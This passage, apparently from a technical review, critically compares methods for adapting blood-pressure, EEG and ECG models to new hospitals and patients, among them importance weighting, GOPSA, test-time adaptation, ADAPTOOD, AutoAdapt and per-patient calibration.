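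Weighting worked better within PulseDB, where the signal processing is the same. It lowered the VitalDB-trained network's error on new MIMIC patients from 20.29 to 18.17 mmHg, closing a little under half of the gap to a network trained on MIMIC (15.47 mmHg). For a network trained on both VitalDB and MIMIC, weighting lowered the error on VitalDB's AAMI test set from 21.75 to 17.82 mmHg.

But the average gain within PulseDB was only 0.36 mmHg for SBP, and over a third of that comes from one result that looks wrong. Weighting apparently cut another VitalDB network's error on one set of MIMIC patients from 20.67 to 10.17, almost as low as the error of a network trained on those patients. On a different set of MIMIC patients, the error with the same weighting was still 19.06.

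A hospital that knows its distribution of blood pressures also knows the mean, so a fair test compares weighting with predicting that mean for every patient. Only 7 of the 36 weighted results on outside datasets were better than this baseline, six of them on the small BCG dataset. Importance weighting may still be worth trying when the new signals were processed in the same way as the training signals. For a hospital that doesn't know its distribution in advance, Moulaeifard and colleagues suggest testing weights that make all pressures equally common, but they haven't tried this.

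### Re-centring EEG from sites with different ages

A hospital that knows the average true value in its cohort can also keep the model unchanged and add a constant to every estimate. *Geodesic Optimization for Predictive Shift Adaptation on EEG data* (Mellot, Collas and colleagues, 2024) compared this with a more elaborate method, GOPSA, for estimating age from EEG in 1,564 people at 14 sites in nine countries. The age ranges differ widely between sites, so both the signals and the true values shift.

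They described each recording by its covariance matrices, one for each of 49 frequencies. A covariance matrix is a table that gives the strength of the signal at each of 19 electrodes and how closely each pair of electrodes varies together. A different amplifier changes all of a site's matrices in a similar way. Re-centring tries to undo this by removing the site's average matrix $\bar\Sigma_k$ from each person's matrix $\Sigma$:

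$$\phi = \log\left(\bar\Sigma_k^{-\alpha/2}\;\Sigma\;\bar\Sigma_k^{-\alpha/2}\right)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the site's average completely, and setting $\alpha = 0$ changes nothing. A linear regression then estimates age from the entries of $\phi$.

With a single electrode, the matrix is one number, the signal's power, and the formula gives a person's log power minus $\alpha$ times the site's average log power. Suppose log power falls by 0.01 per year of age. People at site A are 20 on average, with a mean log power of 1.8. People at site B are 60 on average, so their mean should be 1.4, but B's amplifier adds 0.3 and raises it to 1.7. Full re-centring ($\alpha = 1$) sets both means to zero. This removes the effect of the 40-year age difference along with the amplifier's effect, so the regression predicts the same average age for both sites. Using $\alpha = 0.18$ at B and 0 at A would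 lower B's mean to about 1.4 and preserve the effect of age.

GOPSA learns how far to re-centre each site's data. In training, it fits this amount, $\alpha$, for each site together with the regression. At a new site, it keeps the regression fixed and chooses the $\alpha$ that makes the average estimated age equal the site's true mean age. This requires the site's mean age but no individual ages.

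Mellot and colleagues trained on five different combinations of sites and tested each time on the remaining sites. The table gives Spearman's $\rho$ for two of the combinations and the average for all five. Spearman's $\rho$ measures how well the estimates rank people by age, with 1 being perfect. The last column gives the average error in years across all five combinations.

| | Barbados, Chongqing, Germany, Switzerland | Bern, Cuba, Switzerland | Mean of five | Mean error, years |
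|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site's mean age for everyone | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 9.6 |
| No adaptation | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 12.0 |
| Full re-centring | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 17.0 |
| Added constant | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 8.6 |
| GOPSA | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 8.4 |

Full re-centring did worse than no adaptation in every combination. Alignment methods fail in the same way when a disease is more common in one cohort, but here the size of the loss of accuracy is known. Learning a partial shift, as GOPSA does, corrects the problem, but most of the improvement comes from knowing the mean age. The added constant, which also uses the mean age, comes within 0.02 of GOPSA's average $\rho$ and within a quarter of a year of its average error.

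GOPSA also didn't rank people best in the second combination. It scored 0.72, against 0.73 with no adaptation and 0.75 for GREEN, a deep network with no adaptation step. Its average error was slightly lower than GREEN's, though. In the combination with the most training sites, the added constant explained slightly more of the variance in age.

Every hospital records age, so the required mean is easy to get. For blood pressure or a diagnosis, someone has to measure a representative sample first. Mellot and colleagues estimated the mean from half of the people at the new sites and tested on the other half, so their estimate was more accurate than one from a quick sample would be. They tested only age, and their regression is much simpler than a deep network.

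### Adapting to unlabelled recordings

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model as unlabelled recordings arrive from the new patients. It doesn't need the original training data, which privacy rules may prevent a developer from sharing. In *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026) tried three methods that other researchers had developed outside EEG.

Tent makes the model more confident. For each recording, it lowers the entropy of the predictions,

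$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for class $k$. With two classes, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 as the probability of the favoured class rises from 0.6 to 0.9, whether or not that class is correct. Tent changes only the scales and offsets that the network applies to values between its layers.

SHOT also makes the model's predictions more confident, but it updates the whole feature extractor and trains on the model's own predicted labels. It adds a term that favours equal use of all classes, to prevent the model from putting every recording in one class. Equal use is a poor target for seizure detection because seizures take up very little of most recordings.

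T3A adapts to new patients without changing the network's weights. It stores the features of recordings that the model classified confidently and averages them within each class. It then classifies each new recording by comparing its features with these averages. The average for seizures, for instance, is gradually based more on recordings from the new patients.

Lee and colleagues tested the methods on four pretrained networks and five datasets. Tent and SHOT usually made the results worse. T3A was steadier, and its largest gain was 18.9 percentage points in balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers averaged over the classes) for REVE-Base on the CHB-MIT recordings of children with seizures. But all three methods made the results worse on the Temple University recordings labelled normal or abnormal. The table shows changes in balanced accuracy for sleep staging from in-ear electrodes,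 a type of recording that none of the networks had been pretrained on.

| Network | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | −6.4 | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| TFM-Tokenizer | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| REVE-Base | −3.2 | −1.8 | +3.7 |
| REVE-Large | −1.8 | −6.8 | +2.2 |

Even T3A's gains may be smaller than they look. On the ear recordings, T3A raised REVE-Large's balanced accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered its kappa, the agreement with human scorers beyond chance, by 0.01. On the children's recordings, T3A clearly improved the REVE networks' balanced accuracy, but there was no clear improvement in AUROC. A method can produce that pattern by detecting more seizures while also raising more false alarms, without getting any better at telling seizures from normal EEG. Choosing a new alarm threshold might improve balanced accuracy in the same way.

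The benchmark also provides little evidence about moving a model between hospitals. For each dataset, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled recordings from some patients, then adapted it to other patients in the same dataset. The machines and labelling practices therefore matched, which left less for adaptation to correct. A classifier trained at another hospital would have more room to improve, but its initial predictions would also be worse, and all three methods build on those predictions.

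*Test-Time Adaptation for ECG Classification via SQI-Gated Self-Training and Beat-Rhythm Consistency* (2026) reports similar problems with ECG. It applies a classifier trained on German ECGs to Chinese and American ones, and describes the generic methods as brittle. Its own method reduces or blocks updates when the signal is noisy, and guides the remaining updates using the relation between individual beats and the overall rhythm.

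Most of these methods depend on class probabilities, so they don't directly apply to a model that estimates blood pressure as a number. *RECAST* (2026) describes an exception, Test-Time Calibration, which adapts to the incoming signal and uses occasional labelled measurements.

### Learning during the operation

Ten minutes after a model forecasts a patient's blood pressure, the arterial catheter has recorded the actual pressure over that time, so the model can train on the patient's own recent data without anyone having to label it. Li, Zhan and colleagues used this approach in *Cross-Sample Augmented Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (2026).

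Most patients' recent data contain no fall in blood pressure. Hypotension made up 12.6% of the VitalDB samples, and most patients had it for less than a tenth of the operation. A model that adapts only to a stable stretch tends to predict that pressure will stay stable. Li and colleagues therefore built a bank of segments from earlier patients, with and without hypotension. For each stretch of the current patient's recent signal, the method finds the three most similar segments in the bank, allowing for differences in timing. It then briefly trains the model on these segments and the patient's own data, updating only 1% to 5% of its weights.

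They applied this to two general forecasting networks, TimesFM and UniTS, and tested them on VitalDB and on 130 operations at a second hospital. They had first fine-tuned some versions on VitalDB in the ordinary way. The results are averages over forecasts of 5, 10 and 15 minutes, with VitalDB sampled every 30 seconds.

| | Sensitivity, before | Sensitivity, after | Correct alarms, before | Correct alarms, after |
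|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTS, VitalDB | 43.2% | 50.7% | 71.1% | 66.6% |
| UniTS, VitalDB, fine-tuned | 59.1% | 59.9% | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| TimesFM, VitalDB | 58.9% | 59.3% | 70.9% | 72.2% |
| TimesFM, VitalDB, fine-tuned | 62.7% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| UniTS, second hospital | 43.8% | 53.3% | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| TimesFM, second hospital | 60.8% | 62.4% | 83.3% | 84.0% |

The large gains were for UniTS without fine-tuning. Adaptation changed sensitivity by less than one percentage point in networks already trained on VitalDB patients. An older form of test-time training, which doesn't use data from other patients, lowered the fine-tuned UniTS network's sensitivity from 59.1% to 55.2%, although a larger share of its alarms were correct.

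Which cases are borrowed seems to matter. At the second hospital, adding random segments to UniTS lowered its sensitivity to 42.0%, while adding similar ones raised it to 53.3%. The bank of cases there came from 910 of the hospital's own earlier operations, with known outcomes. A hospital with that many could instead fine-tune the model on them, and on VitalDB fine-tuning raised UniTS's sensitivity by 16 points, twice as much as adaptation did. Li and colleagues report no fine-tuned results for the second hospital, so it is unclear which use of the 910 operations works better. They also did not test intensive-care patients, whose blood pressure often falls for different reasons, so surgical cases might be the wrong examples for them.

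### Fine-tuning on a few labelled patients

A hospital that has some labelled recordings from its own patients can use them to continue training the model. The main decision is how much of the network to change. The model may memorise the few patients available if every layer is retrained, but retraining only the last layer keeps features that may not suit the new patients.

Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTOOD*, base this decision on how different the new signals are. They trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation from single-lead ECGs, then fine-tuned it for other tasks with 100 to 1,000 labelled samples. Their method reduces each signal to a single number, measures in two ways how far the new data lie from the original data, and combines the two into a score $D$. The number of layers it allows to change, out of $L$, is

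$$L_{\text{change}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-D)\,L + L\,e^{-aD}\right]$$

where $a$ sets how quickly the second term shrinks. By this formula, fewer layers change as the data become less familiar. Vavaroutas and colleagues describe the opposite, with more extensive fine-tuning for unfamiliar data. Either policy could make sense, but the results can't support the one in the description if the code follows the formula.

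The table gives accuracy on four ECG tasks. Ordinary transfer keeps the early layers fixed, and reweighting gives more influence to original training examples that resemble the new ones.

| Task | From scratch | Ordinary transfer | Reweighting | ADAPTOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal, MIT-BIH | 0.906 | 0.910 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
| Normal or abnormal, PTB-DB | 0.818 | 0.803 | 0.873 | 0.922 |
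| Adult or newborn, MIMIC | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.942 |
| Normal or abnormal, 12 leads | 0.861 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.922 |

Adaptation reduced performance in two cases. Ordinary transfer did slightly worse than training from scratch on PTB-DB, and reweighting did worse on the adult and newborn task, where only 100 labelled samples were available.

ADAPTOOD has the best accuracy throughout, but its measure of shift may not be the main reason. It also tries ten combinations of training settings and keeps the best, which a hospital could do with any method. Without that search, its accuracy on PTB-DB falls to 0.882, barely above the 0.875 of the strongest alternative, a second network that takes the first one's predictions as an extra input.

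The tasks are also weak tests of how well a method handles a change in patients. In one, the model has to tell newborns from adults, so age is what it predicts. A newborn's heart beats about twice as fast as an adult's, so a model could do well largely by measuring heart rate. A more useful test would be whether a model trained on adults can learn to diagnose newborns. In MIT-BIH, the samples are single heartbeats from only 47 people. Vavaroutas and colleagues picked 1,000 heartbeats at random for training, so many of the test heartbeats probably come from the same people.

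#### Choosing between ways to fine-tune

*AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that no single way of fine-tuning works best everywhere. Its system has a set of recipes, each specifying a pretrained network, how much of it to update, how to sample the patients' recordings, and whether to add data from the medical record. The system tests every recipe by repeatedly holding out some of the labelled patients, then combines the recipes that did well.

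A handful of patients can't rank recipes reliably. By the approximation used earlier, an AUROC of 0.70 measured on four affected patients has a 95% range of about ±0.29, far wider than the usual difference between recipes. Wang and colleagues therefore mix the chosen weights $\tilde w$ with a default recipe $w_0$:

$$w = \rho\,\tilde w + (1-\rho)\,w_0$$

The value of $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. It rises with the number of affected patients and with how stable the ranking is when one of them is left out. If there is no usable evidence, $\rho$ is 0 and the hospital gets the default.

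The main test moved networks pretrained on MIMIC-III to ALOTT, a dataset from another intensive care unit, with 64 labelled patients for each task, half of whom had the condition. The table below gives the mean AUROC over six tasks, including dangerous heart rhythms and low oxygen. The last column covers six other tasks on MIMIC-IV, where each training sample contained one to six affected patients.

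| | ALOTT | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier on a fixed network | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Updating the whole network | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| Best other method | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| AutoAdapt | 0.701 | 0.877 |

Updating the whole network gained 0.11 over leaving it fixed when there were 32 affected patients, but lowered accuracy in four of the six tasks when there were six or fewer. This contrast is useful to a hospital with little data, even though the two sets of results involve different tasks.

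AutoAdapt's 0.877 on MIMIC-IV is hard to believe. It is almost 0.3 above every other method and well above the system's own score on ALOTT, which had many more affected patients. For kidney injury, it scored 0.904, while no other method exceeded 0.51. Wang and colleagues used MIMIC-IV as a benchmark while developing the system, so their design choices may be fitted to its test patients. They also used ALOTT during development, but the gain there of 0.045 over the best alternative is at least plausible.

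A separate experiment on ALOTT varied the number of affected patients for one task, predicting when a patient will start a drug to raise blood pressure. With one affected patient, the system always kept the default. With four or more, it beat both fixed recipes, and with 32 it reached 0.747. It still chose different recipes for different samples of patients, so two hospitals with similar patients could get different models.

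### Calibrating to each patient

The largest gain in the PulseDB benchmark comes from training on recordings of the same people who appear in the test. When the XResNet1d101 network was trained on both surgical and intensive-care patients, its systolic error was 9.43 mmHg for people included in the training data and 13.97 mmHg for new patients. Including the test patients in training also nearly closes the gap between the two groups. Networks trained and tested on a single group had errors of 9.09 mmHg for surgical patients and 9.52 mmHg for intensive-care patients, compared with 12.70 and 15.47 mmHg when the patients were new.

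Much of the difficulty with new patients is therefore in finding each person's usual pressure. Suppose patients' averages have a standard deviation of 17 mmHg, and each person's pressure has a standard deviation of 12 mmHg around their own average. Guessing the overall average for everyone then gives an error of about 16.6 mmHg, close to the benchmark's 16.66 for the median guess. Guessing each person's own average gives about 9.6, without using the pulse. The standard deviations are only illustrative, but with values like these a network could reach an error near 9.43 by recognising the patient. Moulaeifard and colleagues compare their networks with the overall median, not with each patient's own average, so the pulse's contribution remains unknown.

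On unseen patients, the calibrated network had an error of 15.53 mmHg, 1.6 mmHg higher than that of the network trained for new patients, so memorising patients did not help it with new ones. A developer who reported only its 9.43 mmHg error on patients it had already seen would make it look ready for use on new patients when it isn't.

This form of calibration is also far more demanding than a single cuff reading. The training set has about 326 ten-second segments per patient, or 54 minutes of signal with pressures from an arterial catheter. A wearable device would more realistically take one cuff reading $y_0$ and add the change in the network's estimate since then:

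$$\hat y_t = y_0 + f(x_t) - f(x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the pulse at the time of the reading and $x_t$ is the pulse now. This cancels any constant error for that person, including one due to age, sex or the pull towards the training average. It doesn't correct a network that responds too weakly to change. If the network picks up about 27% of a change in pressure, as the earlier estimate for VitalDB suggests, a rise from 120 to 160 mmHg would appear as a rise to 131. That estimate comes mostly from differences between people, and the pulse may follow changes within one person better or worse. Either way, a calibrated device can be accurate for hours while pressure is steady and still miss the change that matters.

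Testing a model on the same people it was trained on is fair if every future user will supply the same kind of calibration data, but misleading if the model is meant for anyone, including people who supply none. Potail and colleagues describe a confirmed case of this overlap in PPG2ABP, a network that reconstructs the arterial pressure wave from the pulse signal. Its published code cuts recordings into overlapping ten-second windows and divides them at random, so windows from one patient, and even some of the same seconds of signal, can appear in both the training and test sets. Only one of the studies that Potail and colleagues compare added an external test, which used cuff readings from 26 people.

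Testing a model on patients it wasn't trained on doesn't remove every shortcut. *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* (2026) examines models that predict the change in blood pressure since calibration. If the test data include the calibration measurement, the correct answer for that row is close to zero, and a model can predict it from any input that identifies the row. Dropping those rows and comparing the model with a baseline that repeats the last cuff reading would show whether the pulse signal improves the prediction.
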